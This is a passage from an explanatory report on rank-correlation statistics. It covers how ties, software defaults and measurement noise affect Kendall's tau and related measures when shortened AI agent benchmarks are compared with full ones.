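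The case is different if the tie is in the reference. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DataSense-Bench*, asked AI agents to choose five groups of training data and predict which would be most useful. They then trained a small model on each group and compared its scores with the predicted order, using Spearman's rho with midranks. If all five models have the same score, rho is undefined, and they leave that run out of the average rho but keep it in their other averages. Excluding it from the average rho is reasonable because there was no order for the agent to predict. They also assign −1 to a run in which the agent fails to submit a valid answer, which they describe as a penalty, not a correlation. The penalty is heavy, since an agent with two runs at 0.80 and one failed run averages 0.20, whereas scoring the failure as 0 would give 0.53.

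### What common software calculates

Most papers say "Kendall's tau" without a letter, so the software often decides which coefficient readers see. The documentation of SciPy's *kendalltau*, a function in the main scientific library for Python, lists tau-b as the default and tau-c as the alternative. It does not offer tau-a, on the grounds that both versions reduce to it when there are no ties. Its formula for tau-b looks different from the one above, but is equivalent:

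tau-b = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. T counts pairs tied only in the first ranking, and U counts pairs tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both rankings count in neither T nor U. For the six agents, tau-b is 7/√(12 × 14), as before.

Tau-c uses a different denominator, which depends on the number of agents and on m, the number of distinct scores in whichever ranking has fewer. The subset has three distinct scores, so m = 3 and tau-c is 0.583. Switching from tau-b to tau-c raises the reported agreement from 0.540 to 0.583 on the same data.

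The standard correlation function in R, a programming language for statistics, similarly calculates tau-b when there are ties. It calculates Spearman's rho as the correlation of the ranks, according to R Core Team's *Correlation, Variance and Covariance (Matrices)*. SAS's *The CORR Procedure* documents tau-b for SAS, a commercial statistics package. Tau-a is usually harder to find. ircor's *Kendall tau Rank Correlation Coefficients* describes an R package by Urbano and Marrero with separate functions for tau-a and tau-b.

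Because of these defaults, a paper may print one formula and compute its results with another. Katerenchuk and Rosenberg give the formula for tau-a, but their reported values match tau-b. They report a tau of 1.0 for the ten-item list compared with itself. Ten of the list's 45 pairs tie, so tau-a would be 35/45 = 0.778. For the reversed list they report −0.8, but tau-a would be −0.622.

Somers' D depends on the order of the inputs. SciPy's *somersd* divides the tau-a of the two rankings by the tau-a of the first ranking with itself, so entering the reference first gives 0.500 for the six agents and entering the subset first gives 0.583.

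When all the agents tie, SciPy issues a warning and returns "nan" for rho, and R's correlation test returns a missing value for both tau and rho.

Ties also affect the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the two rankings were unrelated. According to R Core Team's *Test for Association/Correlation Between Paired Samples*, R by default calculates an exact p-value for tau only if there are fewer than 50 items and no ties, and otherwise uses an approximation. In R's example of nine lots of canned tuna with no ties, the exact p-value is 0.060 and the approximate one is 0.048, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. With nine agents and a single tie, R would report only the approximate value.

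### What does a tie mean?

All the coefficients so far treat a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant. This is right if a tie means that the evaluation failed to find a difference, but less clearly right if it means that the two agents are equal. Kendall, in a passage that Urbano and Marrero quote, says that ties arise either because the items really cannot be distinguished or because the observer is "unable to discern such differences as exist". Tau-a and tau-b both treat a tie as a failure to discern a difference.

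Emond and Mason argued for the first in 2002, while studying how to merge several rankings into a single consensus, where a judge may deliberately rank two items as equal. They considered tau-b flawed for such rankings and proposed a replacement, tau-x. D'Ambrosio's *tau_x* documents an R function that calculates it.

Tau-x gives each agent in a pair a score against the other: 1 if it is ahead or level, and −1 if it is behind. Two tied agents therefore both score 1. Multiplying the scores from the two rankings, adding up over all agents and opponents, and dividing by n(n − 1) gives a coefficient that simplifies to

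tau-x = (C − D + B)/n₀

where B is the number of pairs tied in both rankings. Tau-x therefore differs from tau-a only in counting a shared tie as agreement. None of the six agents' pairs ties in both rankings, so tau-x is 0.467, the same as tau-a. If agent C had passed 8 subset tasks instead of 7, B and C would tie in both. There would still be nine concordant and two discordant pairs, so tau-a would stay at 0.467, but tau-x would rise to 8/15 = 0.533.

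Tau-x corresponds exactly to a distance between rankings that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell developed. An inversion adds 2 to the distance, a pair tied in only one of the rankings adds 1, and a pair tied in both adds nothing. For the six agents, the distance is 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8. They form 15 pairs, so tau-x is 1 − 8/15, which is again 0.467.

Tau-b does not correspond to such a distance. Suppose one ranking of three agents is X, Y, Z and another is X, Z, Y. A third, halfway between them, puts X first and ties Y and Z. Measured by 1 − tau-b, the halfway ranking is 0.184 from each of the others, so the two steps through it total 0.367, but the direct distance is 0.667. A true distance between two rankings can never be more than the total through a third, so 1 − tau-b is not a true distance. With 1 − tau-x, each step is 1/3 and the direct distance is 2/3, which equals the total of the two steps.

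This is a serious objection to tau-b if the aim is to find a consensus ranking, which requires a sensible measure of distance. It matters much less for comparing one reduced ranking with one reference. Tau-x also has a weakness in that setting. If the full benchmark and the subset are both so hard that every agent scores 0, tau-x is 1, even though the scores give no information about the agents' order. Tau-b is undefined in this case, which is more useful to an evaluator.

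When two agents tie on a benchmark's pass rate, the tie usually reflects missing information about which one is better. Agents B and C both passed 36 of 50 tasks, but probably not the same 36, and a few more tasks would probably separate them. Kendall's treatment suits this kind of tie.

Some evaluators may nevertheless want to give a subset credit for finding that two agents are equal. Urbano and Marrero outline a strict version for future work, in which any pair that is tied in one ranking and ordered in the other counts as discordant. For the six agents, this would add four discordant pairs to the existing two and lower the coefficient to (9 − 6)/15 = 0.200. *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties* (Gazeel, 2025) also treats tied items as sharing a place, but its definition matches a distance Kemeny considered in 1959, in which a mismatched tie counts half as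 much as an inversion.

Urbano and Marrero also consider treating two systems as tied whenever their scores are within a chosen margin, such as 0.05. This is appealing for agent benchmarks, where a gap of one task may mean little, but it leads to contradictions. With a margin of five points, an agent at 62% ties with one at 58%, which ties with one at 54%. The agent at 62% is still ahead of the one at 54%, so no ranking with shared places can represent all three results.

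## Does a tau of 0.80 mean that 90% of pairs are in the right order?

A tau of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order if neither ranking contains a tie. With ties, the 90% figure is an approximation, and sometimes a bad one. Ndzomga, who calculates tau-b throughout his study of shortened agent benchmarks, writes that (τ + 1)/2 is the probability that a subset ranks a randomly chosen pair of agents in the same order as the full benchmark, which gives 90% for a tau of 0.80.

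The formula follows from the definition of tau without ties. Every pair is then either concordant or discordant, so C + D equals the total number of pairs, n₀. Replacing D with n₀ − C gives

τ = (C − D)/n₀ = (2C − n₀)/n₀ = 2C/n₀ − 1

and therefore

C/n₀ = (τ + 1)/2

For the eight agents P to W, the formula turns the tau of 0.786 into 89.3%, or 25 of the 28 pairs.

The share of concordant pairs is also the probability that two agents drawn at random form a concordant pair. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024) describes this as a thought experiment in which a ranking method and an oracle that knows the true order rank the same items. Someone then draws two items at random and scores 1 if the two rankings agree on their order and −1 if they disagree. The average score is tau. At a tau of 0.80, the score is 1 in 90% of draws and −1 in 10%, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. The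 paper limits the experiment to rankings without ties, a condition that Ndzomga leaves out.

### What 90% is worth

The table converts tau into shares of pairs, assuming no ties. The last column shows the number of inversions among 16 agents, which form 120 pairs.

| Tau | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Inversions among 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 60 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 30 |
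| 0.60 | 80% | 20% | 24 |
| 0.70 | 85% | 15% | 18 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 10% | 12 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 5% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 3 |

A subset that contains no information about the agents still gets about half of the pairs right, so the baseline for the 90% is 50%, not 0%. Out of 100 pairs, guessing puts 50 in the wrong order, and a subset with a tau of 0.80 puts 10. The subset avoids 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%, which is the same as tau.

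The percentage therefore sounds better than the coefficient, although the two contain the same information. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) studies automatic metrics that score machine translation, and calls the share of concordant pairs pairwise accuracy. In one set of 14 English–German translation systems, the 21 metrics had pairwise accuracies between 0.626 and 0.813, measured against human judgments. The best metric put 81% of the pairs in the right order, but its tau was only 0.63. The worst had a tau of 0.25.

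Pairwise accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, including pairs that the reference can barely separate. Thompson and colleagues propose a softer version. For each pair of systems, they calculate two p-values for the hypothesis that the first system is better, one from the human judgments and one from the metric. The pair's score is 1 minus the difference between them. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the pair scores 0.9. Under ordinary pairwise accuracy it would score 0, because the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.5. On the English–German data, 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly under the softer version, compared with 108 under the ordinary one. An evaluator with task-by-task results for each agent could calculate the same score.

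### Ties break the formula

Agents A to F from the previous section have nine concordant pairs, two discordant pairs, one pair tied on the full benchmark, and three tied on the subset. Their tau-b is 0.540, so the formula gives 77.0%, but no way of counting the 15 pairs produces that percentage.

Suppose a coefficient divides C − D by some number of pairs N, and U of those N pairs are tied. Since N = C + D + U, adding 1 and halving gives

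((C − D)/N + 1)/2 = (C + U/2)/N

The formula counts each concordant pair as one and each tied pair as a half, which is the average score a tied pair would get if a coin toss settled it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses the same rule to test whether AI reviewers write more comments on weaker scientific papers. It pairs a weaker paper with a stronger one and counts a half when both get the same number of comments. GPT-5.5 scores 0.83, which means that the weaker paper gets more comments in 83% of pairs if coin tosses settle the ties.

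Tau-a, Somers' D and gamma each divide by the number of pairs in an actual group, so each can be converted into a share of those pairs. Tau-b divides by √(14 × 12) = 12.96, which is not the size of any group of pairs, so its 77.0% (9.98 points out of 12.96) is not a share of actual pairs.

| What the share measures | Calculation | Share | Matching coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the full benchmark separates, where a tie on the subset is a failure | 9/14 | 64.3% | None |
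| Pairs the full benchmark separates, with half credit for a tie on the subset | 10.5/14 | 75.0% | Somers' D, 0.500 |
| All pairs, with half credit for any tie | 11/15 | 73.3% | Tau-a, 0.467 |
| Pairs that both rankings separate | 9/11 | 81.8% | Gamma, 0.636 |
| The shortcut applied to tau-b | 9.98/12.96 | 77.0% | Tau-b, 0.540 |

The first share, 64.3%, is the one to use if a tie on the subset leaves a decision unmade, for example because the team would then have to run the full benchmark. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) calls it correct-rank recall. It can't be calculated from a coefficient, because C − D does not determine C. A subset with seven concordant pairs and no discordant ones would also have a Somers' D of 0.500, but its first share would be 50%.

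If the team will pick one of two tied agents anyway, 75.0% is how often it picks the better one when the full benchmark separates the two. The 73.3% covers all 15 pairs, including B and C, which the full benchmark ties. It is the least useful of the four here because no order of B and C is correct. The 81.8% is how often the two evaluations agree, counting only pairs where both put one agent ahead.

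The strict share also needs a different baseline. If we assigned the six subset scores to the agents at random, each pair would have a 3 in 15 chance of a tie and equal chances of the right and wrong order, so the expected strict share would be 40%, not 50%. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), which tests methods for grading answers to open questions, counts only pairs in which one answer is strictly more correct and gives no credit if the method scores both answers equally. It uses 0.5 as the random baseline, which is right for methods that rarely produce ties but too high for methods that often do.

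The shortcut can also favour the wrong subset. The coarse subset from the previous section, which only singles out agent F, has a tau-b of 0.598. The shortcut therefore gives 79.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 77.0% for the original subset. The coarse subset actually puts 5 of 14 pairs (35.7%) in the right order, compared with 64.3% for the original. Even with half credit for ties, its figure is only 67.9%.

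### Newson's argument against tau-b

Newson, a statistician, prefers tau-a and Somers' D because each is the chance of a concordant pair minus the chance of a discordant one, and tau-b cannot be described that way.

Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, describes two lecturers marking the same exam scripts. He writes that if the tau-a between their marks is 0.70, they are "70% more likely to agree than to disagree" about which of two scripts is better. Without ties, a tau-a of 0.70 means that they agree on 85% of pairs and disagree on 15%, a difference of 70 percentage points. His phrase could be misread as 1.7 times as likely, which would be 63% against 37%.

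Newson's measures also make comparisons easier. If a professor's marks have a tau-a of 0.73 with one lecturer's and 0.67 with another's, half the difference is 0.03. When there are no ties, this means the professor agrees with the first lecturer on three more pairs in every hundred than with the second. Similarly, an evaluator can compare two shortened benchmarks against the same reference.

*On the central role of Somers' D* (Newson, 2006) also supports restricting Somers' D to the pairs that the full benchmark separates, which gives 75.0% for the six agents. Newson measures how well X predicts Y using the pairs that Y separates. Here X is the subset and Y is the full benchmark.

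Others share Newson's complaint about tau-b but don't always recommend his alternative. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022), on predictions in medicine, also finds that tau-b has no easy interpretation in words, while tau-a and gamma do. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) recommends gamma, because tau-b may not reach 1 even if the relationship is as strong as the ties allow. This is a good reason to use gamma when the ties are a fixed feature of the data, as with answers on a five-point scale. But shortening a benchmark creates some of the ties, which is how the coarse subset got a perfect gamma. Somers' D is the better choice here, and it equals 1 for any subset that correctly orders every pair the full benchmark separates.

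Spearman's rho cannot be converted into the share of pairs in the right order. Newson notes that it is not a difference between probabilities. For the eight agents P to W, the two rhos are 0.929 and 0.857. Adding 1 and halving would give 96.4% and 92.9%, but the true share is 89.3% in both cases.

### A benchmark where the formula holds

In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) use the formula in a setting where it is exact. They teach language models the rules of an invented physics, then ask them in what order a robot should handle two to five objects. Their main score is C/(C + D), which they set equal to (tau-b + 1)/2.

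In general, C/(C + D) equals (gamma + 1)/2, and (tau-b + 1)/2 is lower whenever tau-b is positive and the ties in the two rankings differ. For the six agents, the two figures are 81.8% and 77.0%. They are equal if the rankings tie exactly the same pairs or have no ties. Sathi and Tiwari avoid ties. They prove that each scene has a single correct order, because a fixed rule settles equal priorities by comparing colour, shape, size and texture, and no two objects in a scene are alike in all four. The model's answer is a sequence of objects, so it has no ties either. As a check, they generated 1,000 random orders for each scene and got an average score of 0.500.

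Their notation is easy to misread because they call the score τ_order, but it runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.441 on one set of scenes, which looks like a moderate correlation but is below chance, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of −0.118. The best score for a robot plan was 0.848, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of 0.696. A reader who took 0.848 for an ordinary tau and applied the formula again would conclude that 92.4% of the pairs were in the right order.

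Sathi and Tiwari's score for robot plans is also not a share of pairs. A plan that the robot's software cannot read has no order, but they give it a 0, the same score as a complete reversal. The standard version of Llama 3.1 8B produced readable plans for only 12.2% of the test scenes and scored 0.057. Since the unreadable plans all count as 0, the readable ones must have averaged about 0.47, close to chance. The penalty is reasonable because the robot can't act on an unreadable plan, but a score of 0.057 does not mean that the model reversed 94% of the pairs.

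### When is the shortcut close enough?

Tau-b and the recommended version of Somers' D differ by a factor that depends only on the number of tied pairs:

tau-b = Somers' D × √((n₀ − T₁)/(n₀ − T₂))

T₁ is the number of pairs tied in the reference ranking, and T₂ is the number tied in the reduced ranking. If the two numbers are equal, the factor is 1, and (tau-b + 1)/2 is exactly the share of pairs in the right order, with half credit for ties. The shortcut is inaccurate if one ranking has many more ties than the other, and the reduced ranking usually has more.

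The next table shows what a reported tau-b of 0.80 means if the full benchmark has no ties and the subset has some.

| Pairs tied on the subset | Right order | Wrong order | Right order, with half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 86.5% | 8.5% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 82.9% | 7.1% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 75.8% | 4.2% | 85.8% |

With 5% of pairs tied, the shortcut is only one point too high if ties earn half credit. If ties earn no credit, the share of pairs in the right order is 3.5 points below 90%, and with 20% of pairs tied it is 14 points below. Ndzomga describes his 0.80 as 10 inversions in every 100 comparisons, but with ties there would be fewer inversions and more undecided pairs.

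The number of ties depends on the benchmark. Ndzomga's filter keeps 39 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and each agent attempts each task five times, so 196 scores are possible and ties should be rare. On CoreBench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the filter keeps 15 tasks. The 38 agents can have only 16 different pass rates, so at least 28 of the 703 pairs (4%) must tie, and probably more do. "About nine pairs in ten" is a fair summary of a tau-b of 0.80 on Terminal-Bench, but on CoreBench Hard a reader would also need to know the number of ties.

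The simplest solution is to publish the counts. For the six agents, a paper could report that, of the 14 pairs that the full benchmark separates, the subset ordered nine correctly, reversed two and left three tied. Readers then don't need to convert tau or decide how to score ties. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, reports tau-b, rho and the proportion of all pairs of models that are correctly ordered. Readers therefore don't have to estimate that proportion from tau, although it doesn't show whether the remaining pairs are inversions or ties.

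Deutsch and colleagues also want evaluators to report the proportion of pairs ranked correctly, because readers understand it more easily than a coefficient from −1 to 1. Their version counts a pair as correct if it is tied in both rankings. This suits translations better than agents, because two flawless translations really are equal, whereas a tie between agents usually means that the benchmark was too short to separate them.

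### Averages over several benchmarks

Ndzomga's 0.80 is an average over seven benchmarks, using the best method of choosing tasks for each. Without ties, this means that the share of pairs in the right order, averaged over the benchmarks, is 90%. The share of all agent pairs in the right order may differ, because the average gives each benchmark the same weight regardless of how many pairs it has.

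The smallest of the seven benchmarks has 22 agents, which form 231 pairs, while Terminal-Bench has 101 agents, which form 5,050. If each tau covers all the agents on its benchmark, Terminal-Bench has 68% of the 7,459 pairs but one seventh of the weight in the average tau. If its tau were 0.92 and the other six averaged 0.78, the overall average would be 0.80, and 94% of all pairs would be in the right order. If its tau were 0.68 and the others averaged 0.82, the overall average would still be 0.80, but 86% of all pairs would be in the right order.

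Weighting the benchmarks equally makes sense if you want to know how well the method will work on another benchmark. But the average can hide a poor result on a single benchmark. Six benchmarks with a tau of 0.85 and one with 0.50 also average 0.80, and on the last one a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order.

Groups in which every item ties also drop out of an average tau-b (see the previous section). Deutsch and colleagues showed how much this can matter by rounding the scores of Metric-X, a leading translation metric, into a few wide bands. Rounding can only remove information, but the average tau-b rose by a large margin because many of the difficult groups now consisted entirely of ties and dropped out. Reporting pair counts would have revealed the problem, since the pairs in those groups would have appeared as ties.

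### The share of pairs is not a win probability

The 90% is the share of all pairs of agents that the two rankings put in the same order. The chance that they agree on a particular pair can be much higher or lower, depending on how far apart the two agents are. The 90% is easy to confuse with a win probability, which is the chance that one particular agent beats another on a task and needs no second ranking.

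In this report's first invented example, agents A, B and C had pass rates of 62%, 58% and 42% on the full benchmark. They ranked in the same order on the harder half of the tasks, so tau was 1 and 100% of pairs were in the right order. But A does not beat B on every task. If the agents pass and fail independently of each other, A passes and B fails on 26% of tasks, B passes and A fails on 22%, and they get the same result on the other 52%. Counting each equal result as half a win, A's win probability is 52% against B and 60% against C.

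The same arithmetic produces both figures, which adds to the confusion. A's chance of doing better than B on a random task, minus its chance of doing worse, is 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04. This difference is a Somers' D, and adding 1 and halving gives the 52%. Newson uses Somers' D the same way to compare two groups of cars, and finds that a random American car in his data is heavier than a random foreign one about 87.5% of the time. Each pair in his calculation is one car from each group, and each pair in the calculation for A and B is one result from each agent. For a shortened benchmark, each pair is two agents that the full benchmark has already put in order. A tau of 0.80 therefore does not show whether the better agent in a pair wins on 52% of tasks or on 95%.

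## How likely is one particular pair to be in the right order?

The 90% that corresponds to a tau of 0.80 is an average over all pairs. The chance that one particular pair is in the right order depends on the gap between the two agents' true scores and on measurement noise. Neighbours one task apart can swap places on any rerun of the benchmark, but the best and worst agents on a leaderboard almost never do.

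### One pair on 39 tasks

Suppose that two agents attempt 39 tasks once each, as many as Ndzomga's filter keeps from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each agent has a true pass rate, p, which is the share it would pass if the supply of similar tasks were unlimited. Its measured score on n tasks varies around p with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true pass rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.24/39) = 0.078, or 7.8 points, so a measured score of 52% or 68% would not be unusual.

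If the two agents' results are independent, the measured gap between them has a standard deviation of

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

The chance that the better agent scores higher is then approximately Φ(true gap/standard deviation of the measured gap), where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean. For true pass rates of 60% and 50%, the standard deviation is √(0.49/39) = 0.112 and the ratio is 0.10/0.112 = 0.89, so the chance is about Φ(0.89) = 81%.

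| True pass rates | Standard deviation of the measured gap | Chance that the better agent is ahead | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 10.7 points | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| 60% and 50% | 11.2 points | 81% | 6% |
| 60% and 58% | 11.1 points | 57% | 9% |

The third column gives half credit for ties. The 39 tasks almost always put the first pair in the right order, but do little better than chance on the last pair. Adding tasks helps slowly, because the noise shrinks only with the square root of their number. It would take about 80 tasks to raise the second pair's figure to 90%, and almost 2,000 for the third.

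### When both agents attempt the same tasks

The assumption of independence is usually too pessimistic. Two agents on the same benchmark face the same tasks, and a list that happens to be hard lowers both scores. Only the tasks on which their results differ affect the gap. If A passes and B fails on a share a of tasks, and B passes and A fails on a share b, the true gap is a − b and the standard deviation of the measured gap is

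√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

If their results are independent, agents with pass rates of 60% and 50% differ on half of all tasks (a = 30%, b = 20%). If instead a = 18% and b = 8%, the gap is still ten points, but the agents differ on only 26% of tasks. The standard deviation of the measured gap then falls from 11.2 to 8.0 points, and the chance of the right order rises from 81% to 89%. In the extreme case, B passes only tasks that A also passes, so A can never fall behind, and with 39 tasks the two tie less than 2% of the time.

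Reducing the share of tasks on which two agents' results differ helps much less when their scores are close. For agents at 60% and 58%, cutting that share from 48% to 24% raises the chance of ranking them correctly only from 57% to 60%.

These calculations need the true pass rates, which nobody knows. *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results* (Urbano and Marrero, 2016) uses the measured results instead. For each pair of systems, it takes the difference in score on every task and uses the mean and standard deviation of these differences to estimate the chance that the true order is the reverse of the measured one. If A alone passes 7 of the 39 tasks, B alone passes 3, and they get the same result on the other 29, the mean difference is 0.103 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, so the estimated chance of a wrong order is about 11%.

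Averaging these chances over all pairs gives the expected tau between the measured ranking and the true one:

expected tau = 1 − 2 × (average chance of a wrong order)

An evaluator can therefore estimate tau from a single grid of results, without a second evaluation. Urbano and Marrero tested the method on 30,000 simulated collections of search queries, modelled on those used to evaluate search systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The estimates were off by about 0.065 on average with 10 queries and 0.035 with 50. They also tended to be too high, especially with few queries. One likely reason is that noise widens the measured gaps, so pairs look easier to separate than they are.

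### The average over a whole group

Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, worked out what happens to the average when a whole group is measured with noise. They assume that the true scores follow a normal distribution, whose standard deviation we can call the spread. Each measured score is the true score plus independent normal noise, with the same standard deviation for every item. The chance of the right order for one pair is then Φ(true gap/(√2 × noise)), the same calculation as before. Averaged over all pairs, it becomes

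expected share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arctan(spread/noise)/π

The formula has a simple geometric explanation. A randomly chosen pair can be plotted as a point, with the true gap on the horizontal axis and the error in the gap on the vertical axis, each divided by its standard deviation. The coordinates are independent and normal, so the points scatter equally in every direction around the centre. The measured order is wrong when the error has the opposite sign to the true gap and is larger in size. These points fill two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arctan(noise/spread). The share of pairs in the wrong order is the share of the circle that the two wedges cover.

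For 90% of pairs to be in the right order, the wedges must cover 36 of the 360 degrees, or 18 each. The spread must then be 1/tan(18°) = 3.08 times the noise. With the 7.8 points of noise calculated above for a 60% agent on 39 tasks, the spread would have to be 24 points, which means about a third of the agents would score more than 24 points from the average. Few groups of agents are that varied, although testing on shared tasks reduces the noise in comparisons between agents.

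Real scores only roughly fit these assumptions. Pass rates stop at 0% and 100%, leaderboards often have a long tail of weak agents, and the noise is greatest for agents with pass rates near 50%. Zuk and colleagues use "Kendall's τ" to mean the share of pairs in the right order, so their τ of 0.90 is a usual tau of 0.80.

### The noise ceiling

The formula compares a noisy ranking with the true one, but an evaluator's reference ranking is noisy too. The noise ceiling is the agreement between two independent runs of the same full evaluation.

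Zuk and colleagues left the comparison of two noisy rankings to future work, but under their assumptions it takes only one more step. If both runs have the same noise, the correlation between their scores is

R = spread²/(spread² + noise²)

The gap between two agents in one run also has correlation R with their gap in the other run. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation R have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(R)/π, so this is the probability that both runs put the two agents in the same order. When the spread is 3.08 times the noise, R is 0.905 and the probability is 86%, which corresponds to a tau of 0.72.

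| Spread divided by noise | Right order compared with the truth | Tau with the truth | Two runs agree | Tau between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.70 | 80% | 0.59 |
| 3.08 | 90% | 0.80 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.87 | 91% | 0.82 |
| 6.31 | 95% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.86 |

Suppose a full benchmark has a ratio of 3.08. The expected tau between two full runs is then only 0.72. A cheap evaluation with the same tau would be as good a substitute for the first run as a second full run, even though 0.72 looks mediocre. A perfect evaluation would reach only 0.80 on average, because the reference itself has 10% of its pairs in the wrong order.

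### How much do agents' scores vary between runs?

Variation between runs is best documented on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software bugs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is). The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model deterministic. Two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different first command and eventually a different result.

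In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, some pairs of agents are much easier to order than others. In the R2E-Gym scaffold at the models' usual temperatures, Devstral 2 averaged 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview 34.4%, both with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If we take these averages as the true scores, a single run of each would put Devstral 2 ahead about 59% of the time. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in the same scaffold, so either of the other two would beat it in practically every run. They calculate that reliably detecting a real difference of two points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

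Five hundred tasks is a lot for an agent benchmark. If the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, as usual, 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 5.4 points on 39. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* allows a similar estimate. It scores 15 agents on outcome consistency, based on (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Since 1 − (2p − 1)² equals 4p(1 − p), an average consistency of c over a set of tasks implies that a single run on n tasks has a standard deviation of about √((1 − c)/(4n)). The agents' scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, which would mean 5.4 to 2.9 points of noise on 39 tasks. This is less than the 7.8 points calculated earlier because it includes only the variation between attempts at the same tasks, not the variation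 from the choice of tasks.

Other agent evaluations are much noisier. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, measured the same unmodified starter agent four or five times on each of five benchmarks. The standard deviation of its scores was 4.5 points on τ³-bench, 7.8 on OSWorld, 10.4 on BrowseComp, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs, but if the standard deviation is 14.5 points, an agent that is truly ten points better than another would score higher only 69% of the time.

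An agent's total score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the work of coding agents, ran one configuration five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on its 100-point index. Yet 16 of the 32 scenarios sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so many of these changes must have cancelled out in the total, which cannot happen on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Qwen scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, so which model ranks higher on that task depends on the run.

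Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a noise ceiling directly in *Accelerate Bench*. Agents in this benchmark try to make scientific programs run faster, and their score is the share of running time saved, averaged over 32 tasks. In the first version of the benchmark, eight agents ran every task three times, giving three complete rankings. Tau for the three pairs of rankings was 0.79, 0.79 and 0.86, which correspond to 3, 3 and 2 inversions among the 28 pairs of agents. All the inversions were between agents with similar scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 finished in a different order each time.

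These results allow a rough check of the formula. The eight agents' average scores have a spread of about 7.3 points after allowing for noise, and a single round has about 2.4 points of noise. The ratio is about 3, so the formula predicts four inversions between two rounds, slightly more than the two or three that occurred. On this benchmark, a cheaper version that reached a tau of 0.80 with fresh runs would do as well as a complete rerun.

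In the current version of the benchmark, 16 agents ran once each. Liu and colleagues resampled the 32 tasks 10,000 times to see which differences in score were larger than the variation between tasks. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents. Below the top two agents, they could not separate any agent from its immediate neighbour.

### Rankings that share the same runs

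Liu and colleagues also removed three of the 32 tasks and got a tau-b of 0.95 between the new ranking and the original. Complete reruns gave 0.79 to 0.86, although the agents and the version of the benchmark differed. The tau-b of 0.95 is higher mainly because both rankings used the same runs. An agent that was lucky on the 29 remaining tasks is lucky in both rankings, which makes them agree more.

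The normal model shows how large this effect can be. Take a full benchmark with a ratio of 3.08, and a subset of half its tasks that would rank the agents identically if luck played no part. Half the tasks means twice the variance from luck. There are then three different answers to how well the subset works:

| Comparison | Expected tau |
|---|---|
| Subset run afresh, compared with one run of the full benchmark | 0.66 |
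| Subset run afresh, compared with the true order | 0.73 |
| Subset scores taken from the same run as the full benchmark | 0.81 |

Researchers who choose subsets from stored leaderboard results, as Ndzomga does, measure the last of these, which shows how much the ranking changes if we drop tasks from existing runs. Someone who later uses the subset to evaluate new agents will run it afresh, and should expect a result closer to 0.73 in this example. To measure that agreement, evaluators have to run at least some agents twice.

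### Tau depends on which agents are in the group

The spread in the formula is a property of the group of agents, so the same cheap evaluation can have a high tau in one group and a low tau in another.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, give a clear example from search engines. At TREC 2024, 75 systems retrieved passages in answer to queries, and both human assessors and an AI judge called UMBRELA decided which passages were relevant. The two sets of judgments ranked the 75 systems with a tau of 0.89, and Upadhyay and colleagues, who reported this result, concluded that the AI judge could replace people. Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the systems that the human judgments ranked highest:

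| Group | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 systems | 0.89 | about 5.5% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

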